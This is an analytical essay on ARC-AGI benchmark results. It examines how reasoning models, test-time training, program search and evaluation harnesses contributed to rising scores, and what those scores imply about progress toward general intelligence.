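In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, 22 points more than Berman's program-writing system scored on the same set that month. OpenAI describes o3 as a language model that has learned to reason at length in writing. If that description is complete, o3 neither runs candidate programs nor changes its weights while it works on a puzzle, and its score is evidence that neither method is necessary.

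### The small puzzle, solved in writing

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before it gives its answer. For the small puzzle whose rule is "mirror left to right, then recolour every 1 as 2", an invented and very short chain might take up three rules in turn:

```
Rule proposed                 Check                                    Result

half-turn, then 1 becomes 2   demo 2 would have 2s in the bottom row   drop
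mirror, then swap 1 and 2     demo 3 would have a 1 in the top right   drop
mirror, then 1 becomes 2      fits demos 1, 2 and 3                    keep
```

The model then applies the last rule to the test input, row by row, and writes out the grid.

The model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network with everything written so far as input. A later pass can therefore correct a wrong guess from an earlier one. Test-time training stores such corrections in the weights, but here the model writes them out, as in "demo 3 keeps its 2, so this is not a swap", and the sentence affects the answer because it becomes part of the input. When the next puzzle begins, the sentence is gone and the weights are unchanged.

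The model acquires these habits beforehand, through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It writes several chains for the same problem, and training makes the chains that ended in a right answer more likely. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) give the number as 16 per question for R1-Zero, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The training method, GRPO, compares each chain with the others for the same question:

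advantage of a chain = (its reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gradient descent then changes the weights to increase the sum, over the chains, of advantage × ln p(chain), with extra terms that keep each change small. If four of the 16 chains are right, each right chain has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The individual steps are not graded, but a habit such as checking a rule against the last demonstration still becomes more common, because chains that contain it end in right answers more often. The slides show accuracy and chain length rising together during training.

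### What happens during the test

OpenAI has disclosed more about training than about inference. When it announced o1, the model before o3, it said that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that results improve with both more of this training and more time to think (announcement reproduced on Longterm Wiki).

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares an early o3 with o1-ioi, an earlier system that relied on test-time strategies designed by people. The early o3 was given no such strategies, yet its rating on the contest site Codeforces was 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs. Training can evidently produce checking behaviour that nobody built in, though the paper is about code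 and not about ARC.

The December 2024 test on ARC involved more than one chain per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI asked for two settings, with 6 and 1,024 samples. On the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the results were:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
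| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

These costs are estimates. ARC Prize has revised them more than once and now bases them on the price of a later model. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost ARC Prize about $5.

Dividing the tokens by the samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both rows, so the larger budget seems to have gone into more attempts at each puzzle rather than longer ones. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the system scored 82.8% with the smaller budget and 91.5% with the larger one, averaging 46,000 and 23,000 tokens per sample. The extra computation there also went into more samples.

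OpenAI has not explained how the system got from 1,024 samples to its final answers. A vote is the obvious method. Any method would have had to compare or combine separate candidates, so this version of o3 very probably used explicit search. But it may have searched through finished grids, as the ARChitects' solver does, rather than rules.

Later commercial systems are also hard to classify. Google has described Deep Think, the most computation-heavy mode of its Gemini models, as following several lines of thought in parallel, but has not published the details. Most other developers don't disclose whether a model generates one chain of thought or many for each request.

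DeepSeek's models are much easier to interpret because outside companies can run them, and two such companies hosted R1-Zero for ARC Prize's tests. *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (ARC Prize, 2025) lists both models as working without search. On the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, R1-Zero scored 14%, using 11,000 tokens and 11 cents per puzzle, and R1 scored 15.8%. OpenAI's o1 scored between 20.5% and 35%, depending on how long it reasoned. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored 5% according to ARC Prize, and Wind's 2020 program search scored 17% on the same set. A single chain of thought from a model with fixed weights thus scored about as well as the best program search of four years earlier, and far below o3.

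### From 3% to more than 90%

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the December version. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that it had tuned the released model for chat and given it less computation than the December version. The released model had also not trained directly on ARC, whereas the December version had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the drop in score came from having fewer samples.

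The released o3 scored 2.9% at medium reasoning effort (3.0% in later listings) on ARC-AGI-2, which was then a month old. In June 2025, ARC Prize still described the results of reasoning models from every major company as "common and complete failure on ARC-AGI-2".

That failure lasted only a few more months. The next table compares o3 with entries from the early February 2026 leaderboard, as listed in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). All scores are on the semi-private set.

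| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium (April 2025) | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high | 54.2% | $15.72 |

Later in February 2026, a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, and in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5%. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* also puts GPT-5.6 above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, at a negligible cost per puzzle. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, is 95.0%, which is about three more puzzles than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of 120.

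The fall in cost matters as much as the scores because it weakens the idea, which the December 2024 results could still suggest, that reasoning in words succeeds only by brute force. A year after those results, GPT-5.2 solved more than half of a much harder set for less money than o3 had needed to solve almost none of it. More computation still helps a given model, but ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

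### Twenty-nine attempts and three judges

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built explicit search around models of this kind. His system cost $38.99 per puzzle and scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced it on 3 February 2026.

For each test grid, the system collects up to 29 answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5: eight from models that read the puzzle as text, ten from models that see it as a picture, and 11 from models that write Python. Land deliberately drew the pictures slightly distorted. He suspects that a perfect drawing leads a model back to reading cells one by one, while an imprecise one makes it attend to shapes and symmetries.

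Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the answers. Each receives the reasoning behind every answer in one long prompt and picks a first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points. A judge can also combine parts of several flawed answers into a new grid.

Land designed the judges for puzzles where most of the models make the same mistake. On one puzzle, 12 answers gave one wrong grid, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges found that nearly all the answers used the same stamping rule and differed only over what happens at the edge of the grid, so they used their two choices to cover both possibilities. Judging solved seven more of the 167 test grids in the public evaluation set than a simple majority vote would have, for 13% of the total cost. Building new grids from parts solved one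 more.

The main limit was still the quality of the attempts. For 22 of the 39 test grids that the system missed, neither the models nor the judges produced the right grid. For the other 17, the right grid was among the answers, but the judges did not choose it. In one of these, the demonstrations show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Most of the answers did not account for the walls, and the judges preferred those answers.

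Land's records also help show how much the Python answers mattered. All 29 attempts ran on 130 test grids, and at least one was right on 108 of them. His counts imply that the Python attempts solved 95 of these, the picture attempts 88 and the text attempts 84. Models that never wrote a program found the right grid for 101 of the 108, so only seven depended on Python. The comparison slightly favours Python, which had the most attempts, and it counts right answers that the judges might not have chosen.

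Some methods that worked in other systems failed in Land's experiments. Giving the model hints from a first attempt, which resembles the refinement loops in Berman's system, reduced the variety of ideas and hurt performance on the hardest puzzles. Instructing the model to identify the objects first and the transformation second had the same effects. Land did not run controlled comparisons of these choices because one full run cost about $2,400. His headline scores also come from single runs.

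The system beat GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting by 20 points, at about 20 times the cost. Within weeks, the new Deep Think outscored it. Land had already written that the advantage of any fixed arrangement of models would shrink as models improved.

### Chollet's reading of o3

Chollet regards an ordinary language model as a store of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model applies it. On this view, GPT-4o failed on ARC because it could only retrieve programs, while each puzzle needs a new combination. In ARC Prize's announcement of the o3 results, he speculated that o3 makes such combinations by searching at test time through possible chains of thought, each of which is a program in natural language. He also speculated that a second model might guide the search by evaluating partial chains, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero evaluates moves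 in a board game.

He also named two differences between the system and the program search he had long recommended. A computer can't run a chain of thought on the demonstrations to check it, so another model has to judge it and may be wrong. He also thought the system depended on chains that human experts had written or labelled. R1-Zero's score weakens the second point, because DeepSeek trained the model without such chains and it came within two points of R1, which was trained with them.

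Chollet's main evidence was that one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, which he attributed to exploring an enormous number of paths, with backtracking. The number of samples is a simpler explanation, since about a thousand separate attempts of 56,000 tokens each come to 57 million tokens, even with no branching inside any of them. The token count is therefore not evidence of a guided search within each attempt, though such a search remains possible.

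Nat McAleese of OpenAI described the model differently. On the day of the announcement, he posted that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" and that o3 came from scaling up the same reinforcement learning. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes the post, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* gives a similar account of his views. McAleese was describing the model, not answering Chollet, and OpenAI could still have run that model 1,024 times and compared the results. The programming paper is better evidence because OpenAI says directly there that o3 used no human-designed test-time strategies, at least on programming problems. According to Kowatek, Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind went further and called combining search with reinforcement learning a dead end.

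A controlled comparison could decide between these accounts by giving one reasoning model the same number of tokens per puzzle, either as one uninterrupted chain or as many branches that a second model prunes. The single chain should lose most of the score if Chollet is right about where o3's ability comes from, and keep most of it if McAleese is right. OpenAI has published no such comparison for o3 on ARC. R1's 15.8% with a single chain seems to support Chollet, but o3 differed from R1 in its training as well as its sampling.

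The blogger anokas, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, describes another possible test, which is to enlarge a puzzle's grids by copying every row and column. The rule stays essentially the same, so a solver that searches for a rule and runs it as code should do about as well on the enlarged puzzle. OpenAI's o1-mini solved one puzzle but consistently failed on the enlarged version. This is evidence against the model having anything like an exact program, but not against search in words, because a model that has found the right instructions must still carry them out cell by cell, which becomes harder as the grid grows.

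### Search and symbols inside a single chain

The chain of thought may itself contain a search, even if nothing outside it is searching. In the small puzzle, the model proposed three distinct rules, tested each on the demonstrations and kept one, which is explicit search by the definition used so far. Chollet and colleagues quote similar behaviour from real models, including a passage where Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and that it will look for alternatives. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, explained the value of extra thinking time to Sequoia Capital using the example of sudoku, where a solver can try many possibilities and easily recognise the right one.

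But this kind of search considers very few candidates. The chain needed three guesses to find the two-step rule, while the enumerating solver described earlier ran up to 10,100 programs. The chain's search succeeds almost entirely because the network, through its weights, proposes good rules.

Some chains also contain almost no search. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. Ninety-six tokens are too few to write down and test many rules. The puzzle is public, so it may have been in the model's training data, but the example still shows that a long chain doesn't prove that a puzzle needed one.

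Reasoning in words is harder to classify as symbolic or not. "Mirror left to right, then recolour every 1 as 2" is an explicit rule made of discrete parts, and a person could read it, change it or apply it to another grid. ARC Prize calls language a vocabulary for reasoning, comparable to a hand-written set of grid operations, and suggests that R1-Zero's training created such a vocabulary without human help. But a sentence, like the English instructions in Berman's system, has no effect until the network interprets it, and the network may misinterpret it.

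The rule a model writes in its chain of thought may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers could test this on an open model by changing "mirror" to "half-turn" in the chain of thought just before the model writes its answer. If the grid changed to match, the written rule would be guiding the result. If the model still gave the mirrored grid, the rule would be stored somewhere else, and the text would be closer to a commentary. The outcome would probably differ from puzzle to puzzle.

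### Colour names that were not in the prompt

Chollet and colleagues raised a different objection in their January 2026 report on the 2025 contest. They argue that current models' reasoning works only in areas that their training data cover well, and that human reasoning has no such limit. A model trained on a great deal of public ARC material can be too well prepared even for hidden test puzzles if they closely resemble the public ones. They believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether any developer intended it.

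Their evidence is a line of reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, the colours that ARC's own software uses. The prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither colours nor ARC, so the model must have learned the colour code in training.

This is convincing evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't establish how much that helped. The colour code appears wherever people discuss or program for ARC, and knowing it doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues write that they cannot measure the effect. The December version of o3 is a clearer case of preparation, because OpenAI trained it on ARC puzzles. But those puzzles came from the public training set, whose stated purpose is to teach test-takers the basic concepts they will need.

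Land's two scores provide some evidence against simple memorisation. His system got 76.1% on the public evaluation puzzles, whose answers are online, and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. If the models had been recalling answers, the gap should have been much larger. Part of the gap has other causes, since the semi-private run lacked tools for testing code and had an unreliable connection to OpenAI's models.

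The best reply to the objection is that scores change a great deal when the model's knowledge stays the same. On ARC-AGI-1, o1 scored 20.5% at its low setting and 35% at its high setting, and GPT-5.2 gained almost ten points on ARC-AGI-2 between high and extra high. These settings change how long a model thinks, not what it has learned, so the gains came from longer reasoning. Knowledge of ARC can't explain them by itself, although the extra thinking may help only because the model already knows ARC.

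Neither reply addresses the claim that models are well prepared for this *kind* of puzzle. The public and semi-private sets are alike by design, so a model with thorough practice in the style would do well on both. The timing also fits this explanation, since models failed on ARC-AGI-2 when it was new and succeeded after its public puzzles had been online for most of a year. But the models also improved in many other ways during that time. Testing them on new puzzles of equal difficulty in an unfamiliar format could separate the effect of practice from that of general improvement. The experimenter would have to allow for the effect of the format itself, since Land found that merely writing the grids in a less suitable notation could lower performance by around 10%.

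ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, comes closest to such a test, and its results are mixed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found models mistaking the new games for ones they already knew. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once Astra had grasped a game, it needed fewer actions than people to carry out a solution.

### Which method is still necessary

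The knowledge-coverage objection weakens the scores as evidence about intelligence more than as evidence about method. Even if training prepared a model well for a puzzle, the model didn't need gradient steps at inference time to solve it.

Puzzles like these therefore don't require gradient descent at inference. On the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the two Qwen models that Nguyen and Trinh ran with fixed weights beat their best test-time training system by about 11 and 24 points. This evidence doesn't depend on what companies disclose about their commercial models.

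The evidence that symbolic search is unnecessary is less clear at this level, because the Qwen systems wrote Python programs and tested them on the demonstrations. R1-Zero used neither program search nor weight updates at inference, but it solved only 14% of an easier set. The scores above 80% come from commercial systems whose inference methods are partly secret. Land's text and picture attempts found the right grid for most of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without running a program, and they are the best available evidence that those puzzles don't require executable programs.

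The original case for symbolic search rested on exact execution and on testing large numbers of candidates by running them. A chain of thought has neither. Its operations are ordinary words that no designer chose for the purpose, it tries few rules, and a neural network both proposes and applies them. A defender of symbolic search can still answer that these models search in words. But if that counts as symbolic search, a transformer trained by gradient descent can learn to do it, which is roughly what the critics of hand-designed methods had maintained.

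The same scores also cast some doubt on the claim that gradient descent at inference is *sufficient*. People and reasoning models solve most of ARC-AGI-2, while systems built on test-time training solve about a third. But those systems run within the contest's limits and use small networks, and NVARC costs about 20 cents per puzzle. No one has published the result of training a leading reasoning model on each puzzle while it works on that puzzle, so the gap may be due to the size and preparation of the networks rather than to the method.

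## What the results imply about progress toward general intelligence

Some people draw a conclusion from the ARC results that goes far beyond grid puzzles. Their argument has four steps:

1. Sceptics said that machines would not solve ARC without new ideas.
2. Gradient descent during the test, an old idea, then produced leading scores.
3. Methods that already exist may therefore overcome other supposed barriers too.
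4. So general intelligence may be nearer than the sceptics think.

*I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a 2025 forum post, cites test-time training, CompressARC and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model as signs that networks which keep learning while in use were close to maturity. It gave about a 75% chance that, by 1 February 2026, this research would produce a model with GPT-4's command of language and at most a tenth of its weights. A betting site put the chance of something similar at 12%, and later 9%. One commenter compared the Hierarchical Reasoning Model to AlphaZero trained on Go, a network of about the same size that plays one game superbly and does nothing else.

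Large language models from the major companies have since taken the top scores on all three versions of ARC. The post predicted that other designs would reach human-level intelligence sooner than large language models. But its argument doesn't depend on which design gets there first, so each step has to be checked separately.

### What the sceptics said was missing

Chollet doubted that pretraining alone could prepare a network for unfamiliar puzzles. In a 2025 conference talk abstract, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he still wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". So far he has been right. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest language models of March 2026 did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without reasoning first.

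Test-time training adapts a system during the test, which Chollet said was needed. Its success is evidence against the view that this adaptation has to be a search through symbolic programs, but it is consistent with the view that pretraining alone would fail.

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a simple network that had learned to copy binary numbers from even examples only. Given an odd number, it got the last digit wrong, because that digit had been 0 in every example. A rule with a variable in it, "the output is whatever the input is", copies odd numbers correctly too. Marcus concluded that a mind needs operations over variables, and he has long argued for systems that combine neural networks with symbols. Case and Danger cite him as an early advocate of such hybrids.

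Solvers that use test-time training shuffle colours to get around the problem Marcus described. If every colour appears in every role during training, the network never faces the equivalent of a digit it has not seen in last place. But people had to think of the shuffling. Marcus also never claimed that a machine must enumerate programs, so the success of gradient descent on ARC does not refute most of his position.

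Whether the methods that worked were "new ideas" depends partly on whether a new combination of old parts counts as new, and hardly anything in the field would be new if it didn't. Dynamic evaluation dates from 2010, and gradient descent is far older. But the solvers that did well in 2024 also needed pretrained language models and hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles, neither of which existed in 2010. Reasoning models have a similar history. The ARC Prize Foundation traces them to chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an external technique used with GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into o1. An optimist can call these developments engineering, while a sceptic can call them the idea that was missing.

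The second step of the argument also needs qualifying. Test-time training won the 2024 and 2025 contests, where entries had to run on modest hardware, but outside the contests o3 overtook it within weeks of the preprint by Akyürek and colleagues. Old gradient methods overcame part of one barrier, which is weak evidence about whether they will overcome others.

Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, made a prediction that is easier to test. In ARC Prize's review of the 2025 contest, he wrote that he expected the coming ARC-AGI-3 to need new ideas. He thought one idea still missing was a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. He placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" in "the realm of science fiction".

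### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 was built to test skills that the static puzzles do not. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player must work out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then apply what was learned to harder levels that combine it with new mechanics.

The designers took more care over novelty than they had with the earlier versions. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private, and the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones. The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could play both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on their first encounter with it.

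The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, the upper-median performer among the people who finished the level. The model's score for a level is

(baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level, and later levels carry more weight. Suppose the baseline is ten actions on each of five levels. A model finishes level 1 in 10 actions, level 2 in 20 and level 3 in 40, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its score for the game is

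(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 15 = 11%

where 15 is the sum of the weights 1 to 5.

eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports complaints that the squaring was designed to make models look bad. It does lower their scores, but by a limited amount. ARC Prize stops a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so squaring can shrink the credit for a finished level by a factor of five at most. The best score at release, 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 as rescored in April 2026, would have been no more than about 2.5% without it. A model could get 0.50% by finishing the opening level at human speed in about four of the 55 semi-private games and nothing else.

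A score of 100% is also more than most people would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

A more serious limitation is that the score counts only actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by priors and experience, but this score leaves out training, which gives a large model nearly all the experience it brings to the game. The score measures how efficiently a player explores, which is only part of how efficiently it learns.

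### From 0.50% to 62.7%

Scores stayed about the same in the months after the release, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of the two models' runs on the public games. It used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was identifying an effect without working out its purpose. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined them into a plan for copying the picture it had been shown. In another, it finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The game was about pushing and matching shapes, and the false theory caused the run to fail on the second level. GPT-5.5, by contrast, correctly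 identified a mirror effect, but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong without acting on what it had found.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that these findings would strengthen the case of critics who say language models match patterns without building a causal picture of the world. Within months, scores had risen sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8%, ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

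Astra also scored 99.9%, in a test with different software around it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two such harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both, at several levels of reasoning effort:

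| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At equal effort, the better memory adds 36 points at the top setting and 60 at medium. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

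OpenAI had looked into Sol's poor results in July and found that memory mattered. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI stands to benefit from this explanation, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra are consistent with it.

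This casts some doubt on the earlier error analysis. A player who wins a level but fails to learn from it may lack understanding, or may have lost the thoughts that led to the win, and the runs that ARC Prize studied don't always show which. Some errors are harder to explain by memory loss, such as the false belief about teleporting that Opus 4.7 formed and carried forward.

### Help built for particular games

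ARC Prize doesn't allow harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3 on its main leaderboard because, Chollet argues, the designer supplies the intelligence. eWeek reports his view that a truly general system should not need a human in the loop. The ARC Prize Foundation supports the policy with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

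The foundation takes this as clear evidence that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example is less clear, because TR87 isn't one of the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* names as targets. Unless the Duke team knew the variant from elsewhere, their harness had worked on one new game and failed on another, so the gains did carry over in part.

The Provider Adapter results are stronger evidence for the same point, because that harness raised Astra's scores across 55 hidden games without containing knowledge of any game. Whether a score reflects the intelligence of the harness's designer or of the model depends on what the harness contains. Instructions about the games prepare the model for them, while a working memory gives it something every human player already has.

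Nobody outside OpenAI can check how well training had prepared Astra for such games. ARC Prize tries to discount systems that have practised on similar games, but with a commercial model it has to rely on what the developer discloses. The hidden games differ from the public ones more than the hidden and public tasks did in earlier versions of ARC, so such practice should help less than it may have helped on ARC-AGI-2. Practice could still have taught Astra general habits that help in these games, such as testing each key once and looking for what changed.

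### Test-time training has no examples to practise on

In the contest for open solvers that run on limited hardware, the leading methods of 2026 differ sharply from those of 2024 and 2025. ARC Prize awarded a first round of prizes for the best entries up to 30 June and described how those entries work, but gave no scores. None of the descriptions mentions training a network's weights during play.

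The winner, an entry called The Duck by the company Tufa Labs, runs a language model with 27 billion weights that plays by writing Python. It stores the game state in variables, runs code, takes an action, checks the result and repeats. When the conversation gets too long, the system deletes the oldest messages. Tufa Labs reports that hand-built tools made the model perform worse, and that the gains came from better models and from giving the model the board as an image.

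The second- and third-place entries show a model pictures of the board and prompt it for the next action. The third-place entry can also generate competing plans and choose between them, but its best run had all of these features switched off.

Test-time training may be absent because a new game, unlike a static puzzle, comes with no solved examples to train on. A solver could train a network to predict what each action will do, but it would have to collect the examples by playing, and every action counts against it.

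The winner of a preview contest in August 2025 used a small image network and reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, which mapped the states of each game as a graph, scored 6.71%. The ARC Prize Foundation describes both as informed search that explored as many actions as possible in the hope of winning by chance.

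Gradient descent at inference broke part of the first barrier, ARC-AGI-1, but has not led progress on the third. This weakens the argument that success on ARC-AGI-1 will extend to "other supposed barriers", at least if it relies on that method. An optimist can still make the broader claim that some existing method will work, and the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% within six months is good evidence for that.

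### A notation that nobody designed

ARC Prize observed that when the model Astra faced an unfamiliar game, it wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. ARC Prize calls this shorthand a domain-specific language, a term researchers also use for the hand-written operation sets of early program-search solvers.

With the Standard harness, earlier reasoning can affect a later move only through the notes, so the notes must help determine the model's moves. We can't be certain that the rules a model writes while solving a static puzzle contribute to its answer in the same way.

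Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, would presumably welcome this. He argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power outlast methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but then progress levels off.

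Sutton's essay names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, though people sometimes quote it as if it favoured neural networks over search. He advises against hand-written knowledge. By that standard, program search over 55 carefully chosen operations and a neural solver that depends on carefully chosen rotations have the same weakness, and a model that makes up its own notation has much less of it. Tufa Labs' experience with hand-built tools also supports his advice.

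The early ARC results fit Sutton's account less well. Much of the score of Favole and colleagues' solver came from hand-written operations, and test-time training relied heavily on hand-written transformations. Sutton can reasonably reply that these are short-run results, and he agrees that built-in knowledge helps in the short run. But if so, no single contest can be evidence against his account.

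Akyürek and colleagues suggested in their 2024 preprint that the critical factor in solving new problems may be how much computation a system uses at test time, perhaps regardless of whether that computation is symbolic or neural. Some results support this. Program search, voting, long chains of thought and gradient steps have all improved scores on the same puzzles.

However, the suggestion is a poor general rule. Extra search time did not improve Favole and colleagues' results on ARC-AGI-2, and the Astra runs are an even better test because they all use the same model. Every Standard run in the table cost more than every Provider Adapter run and scored at least 35 points lower. Cost is only a rough measure of computation, but the amount of computation alone does not easily explain results like these, and what the system could remember mattered more.

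Marcus could claim the shorthand as support, since he said a mind needs rules with variables. But almost any success would then support him, because a network that writes symbols is a hybrid, and one that writes none can be said to have symbols hidden in its weights. His view rules anything out only if he specifies where the symbols come from. Astra's results are evidence against the idea that people have to build in the symbolic part, but they don't show whether a system needs one.

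Case and Danger argue for symbolic parts because symbolic reasoning is cheap and people can read and verify every step, which would make AI more secure and spread its benefits more widely. They don't claim that a machine needs symbolic parts to reason, so high scores by neural systems don't refute their argument. Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers $13 to $21 per completed game. AlexNot costs a small fraction of a cent per puzzle, though on an easier kind of task and with a far lower success rate.

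Case and Danger also have some evidence that their method works beyond grids. A version of AlexNot rediscovered differential equations from small amounts of noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business. This is easier than discovering new equations, because the designers know in advance what kind of equation the program should be able to find.

### Does success carry over to other work?

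Test-time training has had some success outside ARC, including on some text tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues use it more ambitiously in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), applying reinforcement learning to an open language model while it works on a single unsolved problem. The model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and gradient descent makes the model more likely to produce solutions like the best ones. The researchers report new best results on most of the problems they tried, which included solving a mathematics problem posed by Paul Erdős, writing fast code for graphics processors, and removing noise from single-cell data.

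This result supports one kind of generality, because the same procedure worked in fields unrelated to coloured grids and needed no rotations or colour shuffles. But each problem comes with a program that can score any proposed answer, and the scores are graded finely enough to distinguish a slight improvement from none. Training aims for one excellent solution to one problem and doesn't require the model to improve at anything else. The method also selects promising earlier solutions to build on, which is explicit search. It extends what gradient descent at inference can do in areas where answers are easy to check, but most of what people mean by general intelligence lies outside those areas.

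The evidence on whether Astra's abilities transfer to other tasks is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, who calls the model "a meaningful step change" in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. OpenAI's own tests show gains in mathematics, programming and design. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports these gains alongside results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that company's general index. It fell in the rankings on a test of office work from 44 occupations, and did worse than Sol on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

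From Sol to Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold. If ARC-AGI-3 measured general ability, at least some of that improvement should also appear in an index that averages many other tests. There are other possible explanations for its absence. The index may have contained tasks on which both models were already near their limits, or the testers may have used settings that suited Astra poorly, as happened to Sol on ARC-AGI-3. But those who treat the ARC score as a measure of general ability need to show that it correlates with some other measure.

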